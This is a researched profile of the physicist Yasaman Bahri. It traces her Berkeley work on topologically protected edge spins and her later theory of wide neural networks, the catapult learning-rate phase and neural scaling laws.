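# Yasaman Bahri: from condensed matter physics at Berkeley to Google DeepMind

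## Physics training at Berkeley and the move to machine learning, 2006–2017

Yasaman Bahri is a theoretical physicist who studies why artificial neural networks learn as well as they do. She is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and belongs to the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which the Simons Foundation supports. Her best-known papers give exact descriptions of networks with very many neurons in each layer, and a theory of why a network's errors shrink predictably as it gets more data and parameters. In the abstract of a talk for the *Photon Science Seminar* at SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, she describes her approach as treating AI as "a complex physical system".

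Bahri learned that approach at the University of California, Berkeley. She was an undergraduate there from 2006 to 2010, earned degrees in physics and mathematics, and graduated as valedictorian of the physics department. Her undergraduate thesis, "Scaling Analysis of Quantum Spin Chains", came out of work with the physicist Joel Moore. On an older version of her website, she dates her start in theory to that project, which dealt with entanglement (correlations between quantum particles that everyday objects do not show) and tensor networks, a compact way of writing down the state of many such particles. In 2011 she began a PhD at Berkeley under Ashvin Vishwanath, for part of the time on a National Science Foundation fellowship, and completed it in 2017. Her dissertation, *Quantum Phenomena in Interacting Many-Body Systems*, covers topology, localization and a class of unusual metals.

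### Many particles, and infinitely many

Condensed matter theory studies solids, liquids and other systems of many interacting particles. A physicist cannot predict whether a piece of metal will be magnetic from the behaviour of one electron, because magnetism is a collective property of the electrons. Physicists sort such collective behaviours into phases. Ice and water are different phases, as are magnetic iron and the same iron after heating has destroyed its magnetism.

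Direct calculation quickly becomes impractical as a quantum system grows. Describing a row of N quantum spins, each a tiny magnet that points one of two ways when measured, takes 2 to the power N numbers, which is 2,048 for 11 spins and about a million billion for 50. A real sample holds vastly more particles, yet its behaviour is often simpler. In 100 coin tosses, for example, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about five percentage points. The difference shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tosses, and with 10²² tosses it is far too small to measure. So physicists often let the number of particles go to infinity, where the fluctuations vanish and the boundaries between phases become perfectly sharp, and then work out corrections for finite systems.

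Bahri has described this habit when talking about neural networks. "Statistical effects can become easier to deal with in those limits," she said in Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* (2021). On where to begin with something as complicated as a network, she said in the Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* (2020), "Often you start by taking the limits and perturbing from there."

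### Quantum coherence in hot matter

In *Localization and topology protected quantum coherence at the edge of 'hot' matter* (2013), Bahri, Ronen Vosk, Ehud Altman and Vishwanath asked whether a quantum bit, or qubit, could stay coherent indefinitely while strongly coupled to a system full of energy. A qubit is useful only while it stays coherent, meaning that it keeps the relation between its two possible states. Contact with a hot environment normally destroys that relation quickly, which is why experimenters cool and isolate their devices. The article appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2015.

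Their answer combines two known effects. The first is topological. Certain chains of spins have a leftover spin at each end that behaves as if it were free. These end spins are undisturbed at very low temperature, but when the chain is heated, excitations travel along it and scramble them. The second effect, many-body localization, prevents this. If the forces along the chain vary randomly and strongly enough from place to place, excitations get stuck where they are and cannot reach the ends. Abanin, Altman and colleagues (2018) describe such systems as perfect insulators even above zero temperature. Because these systems never settle into thermal equilibrium, the ordinary statistical theory of heat does not apply to them.

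The model that makes this precise is a row of spins with three kinds of energy term, each of random strength:

- a three-spin term, of strength λ, that couples the x-component of a spin to the z-components of both its neighbours;
- a local field, h, along the x-direction;
- a coupling, V, between the x-components of neighbouring spins.

When only the three-spin terms are present, no term is centred on the end spin, because it has a neighbour on only one side. This leaves one spin's worth of freedom. Three quantities at the end of the chain (the z-component of the first spin, and its x- and y-components each multiplied by the z-component of the second) behave exactly like the three components of a single free spin. They stay constant whatever the energy of the rest of the chain.

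Any real system would also have weak h and V. Because the chain is localized, it still has a conserved edge spin, but that spin extends slightly into the interior, with a tail that decays exponentially. An experimenter who measures the original end spin therefore sees its value drop a little at first and then hold. In a finite chain, the tails from the two ends overlap slightly, so the memory eventually fades, after a time that should grow exponentially with the chain's length.

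To check this, Bahri and colleagues solved chains of 6 to 11 spins exactly on a computer, with typical strengths of 1 for λ, 0.1 for V and 0.05 for h. They averaged over up to 8,000 random chains at the shorter lengths and 290 at the longest. When every spin started pointing up, the spins in the middle quickly lost their direction, while the edge spin kept most of its own. The edge spin's lifetime grew exponentially with chain length, as predicted. When the local fields dominated, putting the chain in its ordinary, non-topological phase, the edge spin lost its direction as fast as those in the middle.

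Using a qubit, rather than just storing it, requires rotating it with an external field. Here the field also couples the edge spin to the interior, so the rotation blurs after a time that does not improve with the chain's length. But every disturbing contribution is proportional to an odd power of the field, so reversing the field changes the sign of each one. The motion then retraces itself and the lost signal returns, an effect called a spin echo. The time over which an echo remained possible also grew exponentially with the chain's length, with the interior effectively at infinite temperature throughout.

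The claim of perfect coherence thus concerns an infinitely long chain, while the numerical evidence for it is a trend across six short ones. Perfect coherence also requires a system completely isolated from its surroundings. Gopalakrishnan and Parameswaran (2019) add that true many-body localization is known only in one-dimensional systems with strictly short-range forces. The 2013 model meets those conditions, but they make higher-dimensional versions, which the article raised as a question for later, doubtful. The article suggested trapped ions, which are naturally well isolated, for laboratory work, but it reported no experiment.

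Her other doctoral papers include *Detecting Majorana fermions in quasi-one-dimensional topological phases using nonlocal order parameters* (2013), written with Vishwanath and published in *Physical Review B* in 2014. Majorana fermions are particle-like states, each in effect half of an electron state, that can occur at the ends of certain wires. The paper proposed measurements that would reveal the phases hosting them by probing many sites together. With Andrew Potter she studied metals in which Fermi liquid theory, the standard account of electrons as nearly independent particles, fails. *Stable non-Fermi liquid phase of itinerant spin-orbit coupled ferromagnets* (2014), which appeared in print in 2015, found that in certain magnetic metals this state is stable and does not give way to superconductivity, and it named candidate materials such as surface alloys. *Phonon analogue of topological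 nodal semimetals* (2014), written with Hoi Chun Po and Vishwanath and published in 2016, applied an idea about electrons in solids to mechanical vibrations.

### Neural networks and the Google Brain Residency

In August 2016, while still a doctoral student, Bahri gave a machine learning seminar at Google Research in New York. The next year she joined the Google Brain Residency, a twelve-month programme with Google's deep learning team. Google had launched it in October 2015 to start people on careers in machine learning research. Google Research (2018) counted 27 residents in the first class. Their degrees ranged from computer science to physics, biology and neuroscience, according to Google Research's *Google Brain Residency Program*, and some had never worked on neural networks before they arrived. Bahri finished the residency in 2018 and stayed at Google as a researcher.

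A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Neurons sit in layers, each feeding the next, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. The weights are the network's parameters. AlexNet, which won an annual image recognition competition in 2012, had about 60 million of them.

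Training means finding good values for the parameters. The programmer shows the network examples with known answers and computes its average error on them, the training loss. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Users care about the test loss, the average error on data not used in training. A network can reach zero training loss by memorizing the examples and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. In practice, networks with so many parameters often do not overfit badly, although classical statistics suggested they should, and nobody could explain why when Bahri entered the field.

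### The shape of the loss landscape

Another puzzle was why gradient descent usually reaches low training loss. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every parameter, and gradient descent moves downhill. With millions of directions and no guarantee of a simple shape, it might be expected to get stuck in a hollow far above the lowest point. Bahri's first machine learning paper, *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory* (Pennington and Bahri, 2017), studies the geometry of this landscape. She and Jeffrey Pennington, a researcher at Google Brain, presented their calculation at the International Conference on Machine Learning that August. Pennington became one of her most frequent co-authors.

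They study the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss surface curves. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. At a critical point, where the slope is zero, the loss rises on both sides along a direction with a positive eigenvalue and falls on both sides along one with a negative eigenvalue. The share of negative eigenvalues is called the index. An index of zero normally marks a local minimum, and a positive index marks a saddle, from which the loss can still decrease.

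For a loss built from squared errors, differentiating twice splits the Hessian into two parts:

H = H₀ + H₁

H₀ comes from the first derivatives of the network's outputs multiplied by themselves, so, like any square, it never contributes negative curvature. H₁ is a sum of the outputs' second derivatives, each weighted by the error on one data point, and can contribute positive or negative curvature. A lecturer at the University of Oxford notes in slides on the paper that the size of H₀ does not depend on the error, while H₁ grows with it. So H₁ should dominate at high loss, supplying many downhill directions, and H₀ should dominate at low loss, leaving almost none.

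To quantify this, Pennington and Bahri replaced both parts with random matrices. Physicists have used these since the middle of the twentieth century for systems too complicated to write down, because the eigenvalues of a very large random matrix follow a fixed curve almost regardless of the individual entries. In the simplest version of the model, H₀ is a Wishart matrix (a random rectangular matrix multiplied by its own transpose) and H₁ is a Wigner matrix (symmetric, with independent random entries), whose eigenvalue distribution is a semicircle centred on zero. The spectrum of the sum then depends only on the loss, called the energy in the paper and written here as ε, and on φ, the ratio of parameters to data points.

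When data is very plentiful (φ close to zero), the eigenvalues can be worked out by hand. In suitable units, those of H₀ all equal 1, and those of H₁ range from −2√(2ε) to +2√(2ε). The smallest eigenvalue of H₀ + H₁ is then 1 − 2√(2ε), which is negative only if ε exceeds 1/8. Below that threshold, every critical point is a minimum. The threshold falls to zero as φ rises towards 1.

The model predicts that, just above the threshold, the number of downhill directions grows as the 3/2 power of the excess loss, so doubling the excess multiplies their number by about 2.8. This is because the density of eigenvalues, near its lower edge, rises as the square root of the distance from that edge. Raising the loss moves the edge below zero by a proportional amount, and adding up the density between the edge and zero gives the 3/2 power. If real networks behave this way, critical points with high loss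 are saddles with many downhill directions, and local minima have low loss, so getting stuck in one does little harm.

Pennington and Bahri tested the prediction in simulations of small networks by comparing the loss at critical points with the number of negative eigenvalues at those points. The 3/2 law held for points of small index. This is limited support for the model, since many other random matrices have the same square-root edge and would produce the same exponent. The loss at the minima was a harder test. On a task that required pure memorization, it closely followed the formula ½(1 − φ)². With half as many parameters as data points (φ = ½), the formula gives 0.125, whereas a linear model fitted to random targets would have a loss of 0.25. Pennington and Bahri had no derivation for the formula and presented it as an open problem.

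Several of the assumptions are hard to defend for networks used in practice. The calculation treats H₀ and H₁ as independent, though both depend on the same weights and data. It also treats the entries as patternless, although real data have patterns. In *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, Fort and Ganguli (2019) brought together measurements on practical image classifiers in which a few directions curve far more strongly than the rest, roughly one for each class of image. A plain Wishart matrix has no such outliers. The analysis also covers only training loss at places where the slope is zero. It leaves out the path gradient descent takes to get there, and it cannot predict test loss, since a network can fit its training data by memorizing random answers and learn nothing that applies to new data. Bahri and Pennington studied both the path of gradient descent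 and test loss with colleagues at Google Brain, this time by letting the width of the network go to infinity.

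## Theory of very wide neural networks at Google Brain, 2017–2020

A network with infinitely many neurons in each layer is in some ways easier to analyse than a real one. Radford Neal, of the University of Toronto, showed this in 1994 for networks with a single hidden layer between input and output. If the weights are random and suitably scaled, the untrained network becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. Statisticians already knew how to make exact predictions with Gaussian processes.

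*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended Neal's result to networks with many hidden layers, more than two decades after his work. Bahri and Jaehoon Lee, who was also in Google's residency programme, contributed equally as first authors. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018.

### From random neurons to a Gaussian process

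The output of a network with one hidden layer is the sum of each hidden neuron's value multiplied by a random weight. The terms are independent, so by the central limit theorem the sum of very many of them follows the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, almost regardless of how the individual terms vary. The variance of the weights has to shrink as one over the width, or the sum would grow without limit.

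The same weights also produce the outputs for every other input, so the outputs for two images are usually correlated. The outputs for any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero because positive and negative weights are equally likely. Its kernel, K(x, x′), is the product of the outputs for x and x′, averaged over all random choices of the weights. A high value means random networks tend to produce similar outputs for the two inputs.

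For deeper networks, Lee and Bahri let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer receives Gaussian inputs from the one before. The calculation starts from the raw data:

K₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′) / d

Here d is the number of values in an input, such as pixels, and x · x′ multiplies the two inputs value by value and adds up the products. The constant σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, and σ_b² is the variance of the biases, which are constants that the neurons add to their sums. Every further layer then applies the same rule:

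K_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

Each neuron applies the function φ to its sum, and E is an average over two Gaussian numbers, u and v, whose variances and covariance come from the previous layer's kernel. For ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, this average has an exact formula. Suppose σ_b² is 0, σ_w² is 2, and two images have the same sum of squared pixel values but no overlap, so that x · x′ = 0. Their correlation is 0 at the input, 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

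No network needs training to make a prediction from this kernel. For a new input x*, the prediction is

k* (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

where y lists the known answers, K holds the kernel between every pair of training examples, k* holds the kernel between x* and each training example, and σ² allows for noise in the answers (I is the identity matrix). The formula weights each known answer by similarity to the new input, and corrects for training examples that resemble each other. In the simplest case, with one training example whose answer is 1 and no noise, the three-layer network above predicts 0.60 for the other image. A companion formula gives the uncertainty of each prediction. In effect, the calculation keeps only those random networks that fit the training data and averages their predictions, which is an exact form of Bayesian inference. "You can calculate analytically what the prediction should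 be," Bahri told Quanta Magazine.

### How the predictions compared with trained networks

Lee and Bahri compared this calculation with networks trained in the usual way on two standard image sets: MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They tuned the settings of both methods on separate validation images. With ReLU neurons, the accuracies on test images were as follows.

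| Data set and number of training images | Trained network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.52% | 92.79% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.71% | 97.65% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.64% | 98.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.25% | 36.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.45% | 47.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.13% | 55.66% |

The Gaussian process was also more accurate at all six sizes when the neurons used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Trained networks approached its accuracy as they became wider, and its predicted uncertainty closely tracked its actual errors. These results bear on the puzzle of overfitting, since a model with infinitely many parameters did at least as well as the finite ones. However, the comparison included only fully connected networks, in which each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. These were weak competitors because they ignore which pixels are neighbours.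 Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were already reaching about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with tanh neurons.

Alexander Matthews and four colleagues independently derived the same correspondence in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which they submitted to the same conference. They let all the layers widen at once and compared the Gaussian processes with finite Bayesian networks. Lee and Bahri compared them with networks trained by a form of gradient descent, which is closer to practice but, unlike Bayesian inference, is not guaranteed to agree with the Gaussian process as the networks widen.

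Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a Google Brain researcher and the last author of the 2017 paper, had already studied the layer-by-layer rule in 2016 with Surya Ganguli of Stanford University and others, as a description of how signals pass through random networks. They used a phase diagram much like those in condensed matter physics. In the ordered phase, where the biases dominate, different inputs become indistinguishable after enough layers, while in the chaotic phase, where the weights dominate, even similar inputs drift apart. Information survives through the most layers near the boundary between the two phases, where Lee and colleagues also found the most accurate Gaussian processes.

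Bahri and others used the same diagram to train extremely deep networks. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues set the initial weights of convolutional networks on the boundary and made each layer preserve the length of the signals passing through it, a condition that Pennington and Ganguli had studied in fully connected networks. These starting weights let them train a 10,000-layer network without the structural aids that very deep networks normally need. The network reached 99% accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, though accuracy levelled off after tens or hundreds of layers.

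### Training as a linear problem

Practitioners train networks by gradient descent, which the Gaussian process result leaves out. Arthur Jacot, then a graduate student in Lausanne, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler supplied the missing piece in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Their kernel multiplies, parameter by parameter, the sensitivity of the output for one input by the sensitivity of the output for another, and adds up the products:

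Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

The neural tangent kernel Θ measures how much a training step that corrects the output for x′ also changes the output for x. In an ordinary network, Θ changes during training, which makes the training equations hard to solve. Jacot and his colleagues proved that Θ stays at its initial value in an infinitely wide network with the standard scaling of the weights.

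Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what this implies for the parameters themselves. Bahri, Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein were among the co-authors. They showed that a very wide network behaves throughout training like its own first-order approximation,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where f₀ is the untrained network, θ₀ its initial parameters and ∇f₀ the list of its initial sensitivities. The approximation is a straight-line function of the parameters, although it can still be a complicated function of the input. It works because the job of changing the output is spread over so many weights. In a layer of n neurons, each weight needs to contribute only about 1/n of the change, so it hardly moves, and the effects of curvature add up to something that vanishes as n grows.

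With a squared-error loss, a formula then describes the whole course of training. The error splits into independent patterns, one for each eigenvector of the kernel, and each pattern decays exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. By the time a pattern with eigenvalue 1 has halved, one with eigenvalue 10 has shrunk about a thousandfold. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training loss goes to zero, so these idealized networks cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The trained outputs again follow a Gaussian process, but generally not the Bayesian one of 2017.

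The proof requires a learning rate (the size of the gradient descent steps) below a threshold, and it shows that the gap between a network and its linear version shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Lee and colleagues checked this on finite networks. For 100 networks with layers of 8,192 neurons, trained on 128 examples, the average output and its spread followed the formula closely. They also trained a residual network, a type common in computer vision, with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and its loss and accuracy curves nearly matched those of its linear version. The gap grew with the amount of data, although more width could compensate. The match shows that real networks can train this way, but because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose wide networks and small learning rates, it leaves open whether they usually do.

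### The objection from feature learning

Practical networks seem to succeed in large part because they learn useful features, the internal quantities they compute on the way to an answer. In a trained image classifier, neurons in early layers typically respond to edges and those in later layers to larger shapes. A network in the standard infinite-width limit cannot learn such features because its hidden neurons barely change during training, so it can only recombine the random features it started with.

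Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour "lazy training" and argued that it is caused by the scale of the model's output rather than by width. Almost any smooth model whose initial output is close to zero becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large constant. If the constant is 1,000, the parameters need to change only about a thousandth as much to produce the same change in output, and over so small a range the model is nearly linear in its parameters. When they made practical convolutional networks train lazily, accuracy on images fell. They concluded that lazy training was unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning.

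In their 2019 paper, Lee and colleagues answered that the linear description had proved accurate for several kinds of network, including the residual one. They also acknowledged mixed performance. In earlier experiments by an overlapping group, infinitely wide networks had matched or beaten many fully connected ones but lost to finite convolutional networks of one common design. In 2021, Chiyuan Zhang, a colleague at Google Brain who was among the doubters, told Quanta that "there are some dots that still need to be connected".

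In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu called the lack of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the neural tangent kernel as a model of practical networks. Their clearest example used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In the kernel limit, the embeddings of American cities and states remained essentially random after training. With a different scaling of the initial weights and learning rates, an infinitely wide network separated the cities from the states, and it beat both the kernel and finite networks on word analogies. Yang and Hu also proved that, for a broad family of scalings, every stable limit in which training has any effect either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The objection therefore applies to the particular limit that Bahri and her colleagues had solved, not to the general strategy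 of taking the width to infinity.

### The catapult

Bahri's group found that raising the learning rate was another way to leave the linear regime. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that practitioners often get their best results at learning rates where the linear theory predicts that training will diverge. Their co-authors were Sohl-Dickstein, Guy Gur-Ari and Ethan Dyer, and Dyer later worked with Bahri on scaling laws.

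Their simplest model has one hidden layer of n neurons that pass on their sums unchanged, and a single training example with input 1 and target 0. The output f is therefore also the error, and the loss is f²/2. The neural tangent kernel reduces to one number, λ, which also measures the curvature of the loss. A training step with learning rate η changes the two quantities exactly as follows:

f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

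λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

When n is very large, the terms divided by n are negligible at first. Each step then multiplies the output by 1 − ηλ, which shrinks it only if η is below 2/λ. Learning rates below this threshold are in the lazy phase, where λ hardly changes. If λ starts at 10, the threshold is 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.15, the multiplier is −0.5, so the error halves and changes sign at every step.

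At a learning rate of 0.3, the multiplier is −2 and the error doubles at each step. In a linear model it would keep doubling indefinitely. In a network with 1,000 neurons and an initial output of 1, the output reaches about 92 in size after seven steps, and the loss rises from 0.5 to more than 4,000. By then f²/n is no longer small, and because ηλ is less than 4, the curvature falls, as the second equation describes. Two steps later, λ has dropped from 10 to about 0.8 and the output is back to roughly 3, after which it shrinks by about a quarter per step. The name "catapult" refers to this jump from a steep valley to a flatter one.

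At learning rates above 4/λ, or 0.4 in this example, the second term changes sign, so the curvature grows along with the error and training diverges. The boundaries between the three kinds of behaviour become sharper as the network gets wider, as in a phase transition. Small corrections to the infinite-width theory cannot reproduce the catapult, because by then all the correction terms are as large as the original ones.

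Lewkowycz and colleagues then looked for the same phases in realistic networks. The lower threshold remained accurate, with λ now being the kernel's largest initial eigenvalue. The upper threshold depended on the type of neuron. For ReLU networks it was about 12/λ, three times its value in the simple model. As predicted, the loss rose at first, which lasted fewer than ten steps in the networks shown, and the curvature then settled at a lower level.

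The evidence that catapults improve accuracy is less consistent. With a fixed number of training steps, the best learning rate was always above the lower threshold, but this comparison favours large learning rates because they change the weights more in the same number of steps. When the researchers gave small learning rates proportionally more steps, a residual network still did best in the catapult phase, while a simpler convolutional network did about equally well in both phases. All the tests used squared error and plain gradient descent, either on the whole training set or on random batches of it, so it is unclear how well the thresholds apply to other common losses and training methods.

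The catapult only partly answers the feature-learning objection. It shows that the kernel of a very wide network can change substantially under the standard scaling. Yang and Hu saw no conflict with their theorem, because it covers a fixed number of steps, while the number of steps before a catapult grows with the logarithm of the width. But the change does not necessarily improve the kernel. The simple model has only one example and a target of zero, so there are no useful features for it to learn. In one of the experiments, a linear approximation made after ten steps, once the catapult was over, matched the full network's accuracy up to a learning rate of 4/λ, so most of the training there was linear again, with a new kernel.

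*Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (2020), a review for physicists that Bahri wrote with Ganguli, Pennington, Sohl-Dickstein and others, connects neural networks to subjects such as disordered magnets, chaos and random matrices. Bahri lectured at a 2022 summer school in the French Alps, and she, Hanin and colleagues wrote up the lectures as *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023). She taught the solvable limit as a case with no feature learning, described the small corrections for finite width as "weak" feature learning, and called the catapult a "strong" form.

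## Explaining neural scaling laws, 2020–2024

Around 2020, while Bahri and her colleagues were studying infinitely wide networks, developers of language models had a more practical question: how much better would a model become with ten times as many parameters, or ten times as much text? Measurements gave a remarkably regular answer. Over a wide range of sizes, the test loss falls as a power law,

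L = C / x^α

where x is the amount of data or the number of parameters, C is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Each doubling of x multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−α), so the measurements lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With an exponent of 1, doubling x halves the loss. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling x lowers the loss by only 7%, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much data or as many parameters.

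Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied these laws extensively in language models in 2020. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Road of Large Language Model*. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) reports that the exponents for both parameters and data were below 0.1. The measurements did not establish why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent.

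Bahri and four co-authors proposed an answer in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), a February preprint that lists its authors alphabetically. Ethan Dyer, her colleague at Google and a co-author of the catapult paper, had used Feynman diagrams, a method from particle physics for organizing calculations, to work out how wide networks differ from their infinite-width limit. Kaplan, another co-author, was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. The other two were Jaehoon Lee, Bahri's co-author on Gaussian processes, and Utkarsh Sharma of Johns Hopkins, who did part of the work as an intern at Google.

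The journal version, *Explaining neural scaling laws*, came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2024. It opens with new questions about how to classify scaling laws and how universal they are, but its abstract presents the same theory. In one wording change, "test loss" became "population loss", the average loss over all possible data, which the test loss estimates.

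The theory distinguishes four cases, according to which resource is scarce and which one grows.

| What grows | What limits the network | How the loss behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Too few parameters | Approaches a limit; the gap shrinks as 1/data |
| Width | Too little data | Approaches a limit; the gap shrinks as 1/width |
| Data | Data (parameters are plentiful) | Falls as a power law with an exponent near 4/d |
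| Parameters | Parameters (data is plentiful) | Falls as a power law with an exponent near 4/d |

Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The first two rows are variance-limited and the last two are resolution-limited.

### Approaching a limit

A small network that receives more and more data eventually stops improving, because it has too few parameters to do better. To see how quickly it approaches that limit, consider the training loss on D random examples. Like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses, it fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√D, and the trained parameters fluctuate with it. If θ is the value of a parameter after training on infinite data, and δ is the deviation due to a finite dataset, then

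L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + L′(θ) δ + ½ L″(θ) δ²

Averaged over many possible datasets, positive and negative values of δ almost cancel, so the second term contributes at most order 1/D. The values of δ² cannot cancel, but their average is essentially the variance, which is also proportional to 1/D. The gap between the loss and its limit therefore shrinks as 1/D, whatever the data or the architecture.

A simple case is predicting the next reading of a noisy instrument from the average of D earlier readings. If the noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1 + 1/D. More data can't reduce the 1, but going from 100 readings to 200 halves the 1/D term, from 0.01 to 0.005.

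For width, the randomness comes from the initial weights. The predictions of finite networks vary around those of an infinitely wide network, with variance proportional to 1/width, and the same expansion gives a gap proportional to 1/width. The number of parameters in a deep network grows as the square of its width, so halving this gap takes about four times as many parameters.

Both arguments require the trained model to depend smoothly on the data and the initial weights. Bahri and colleagues did not prove their result for training on small random batches, the usual practice, but they expected it to hold there too.

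### Resolving finer detail

A network with plenty of parameters can fit every training example exactly, and its errors then occur between the examples. The distance between examples depends on the shape of the data. A photograph with 1,000 pixels is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. But if the photographs all show one cup on a turntable under a dimmable lamp, two numbers, the angle and the brightness, determine every pixel. The photographs then lie on a curved surface in that space. This surface is called the data manifold, and its intrinsic dimension, d, is 2.

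If D examples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional manifold of volume 1, each accounts for a volume of 1/D, so the distance to the nearest example is roughly D^(−1/d). On a two-dimensional surface, 100 examples are about 0.1 apart, and 10,000 are about 0.01 apart. In 16 dimensions, halving the distance takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many examples.

Bahri and colleagues used this to bound the loss. They assumed that the network gives the right answer at every training example and that there is a limit to how steeply its output, the true answer and the loss can change. The error at a new point is then at most a constant times the distance to the nearest example, so the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d).

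In practice it should fall faster, for two reasons. The loss has its minimum where the error is zero, so for small errors it grows as the square of the error. And a network of ReLU neurons is made of many flat pieces, which miss a smooth curve by an amount that grows as the square of the distance. Together these make the loss proportional to the fourth power of the distance:

L ∝ D^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan had already reached the exponent 4/d for parameters in a 2020 preprint, later published as *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022). They argued that a network with P parameters divides the manifold into roughly P regions and fits a separate linear function in each, so P replaces D.

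If the manifold has 16 dimensions, the exponent is 1/4, and halving the loss takes 16 times as much data. Halving a variance-limited gap takes only twice as much data. The language model exponents below 0.1 would correspond to a manifold with more than 40 dimensions.

### One exponent for data and parameters

For models that are linear in their parameters, including infinitely wide networks in the standard limit, Bahri and colleagues could calculate the loss instead of estimating it. The kernel's eigenvalues, which set how fast training fits each pattern, also measure how strongly that pattern is present in the data. In many cases they follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to 1/i^(1+a). A model with D training examples can learn roughly the D strongest patterns. Its loss is what remains:

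L(D) ∝ Σ 1/i^(1+a), summed over i > D, ∝ D^(−a)

A model with unlimited data but only P features (the fixed quantities it combines to make a prediction) can likewise capture about P patterns, so its loss falls as P^(−a). This approximation is accurate when the eigenvalues fall steeply. The authors treated the general case with the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, and found the same exponent.

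The link to the manifold comes from a theorem about smooth functions. If a kernel has t derivatives on a d-dimensional manifold, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as 1/i^(1+t/d). The eigenvalues of typical kernels fall at this minimum rate, so a equals t/d. Progress is slower in higher dimensions because each level of detail contains many more patterns. With ten possible wavelengths in each direction, there are 100 wave patterns in two dimensions and a million in six.

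The symmetry between data and parameters goes beyond the exponent. In the formulas for the loss of these linear models, swapping the training examples and the features turns the dependence on D into the dependence on P, which Bahri and colleagues call a duality. They checked it on CIFAR-10 photographs using features from EfficientNet-B5, an image classifier already trained on another dataset. The loss with a limited number of features closely tracked the loss with a limited number of photographs.

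The calculation assumes that the target contains all the patterns in equal amounts on average, before the eigenvalues weight them. This is true by construction when random weights generate the target. With real image labels, the assumption held only for features from two well-performing networks, and only approximately.

### What the experiments showed

The most direct test used artificial data, whose dimension d the experimenters set by choosing how many numbers each input contained. A fixed random network, the teacher, labelled random inputs, and a second network, the student, learned from those labels. For inputs with 2 to 9 numbers, the exponents for both dataset size and model size closely matched 4/d, which falls from 2 to 0.44 over that range.

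The variance-limited predictions also matched results on real images well. To test the effect of data, the researchers trained networks with only about 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets. To test the effect of width, they trained networks of 64 to 11,585 neurons per layer on just 100 images. The exponents were close to 1 across several image datasets, fully connected and convolutional networks, and two kinds of loss. The width test, however, used conditions that favour the prediction: the researchers kept the learning rate low enough to avoid a catapult, stopped after at most 500 steps, and subtracted the infinite-width loss, which they estimated using the linear theory.

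Two further experiments altered the data. Merging the 100 classes of photographs in CIFAR-100 into broader categories changed the loss but had no visible effect on the exponent. Adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs changed the exponent strongly. Both results would be expected if the exponent depends on the manifold of inputs, since merging classes leaves the photographs unchanged, while noise moves them off the manifold. Bahri and colleagues suggested that the networks may mainly be learning the structure of the images, and that the particular task matters less.

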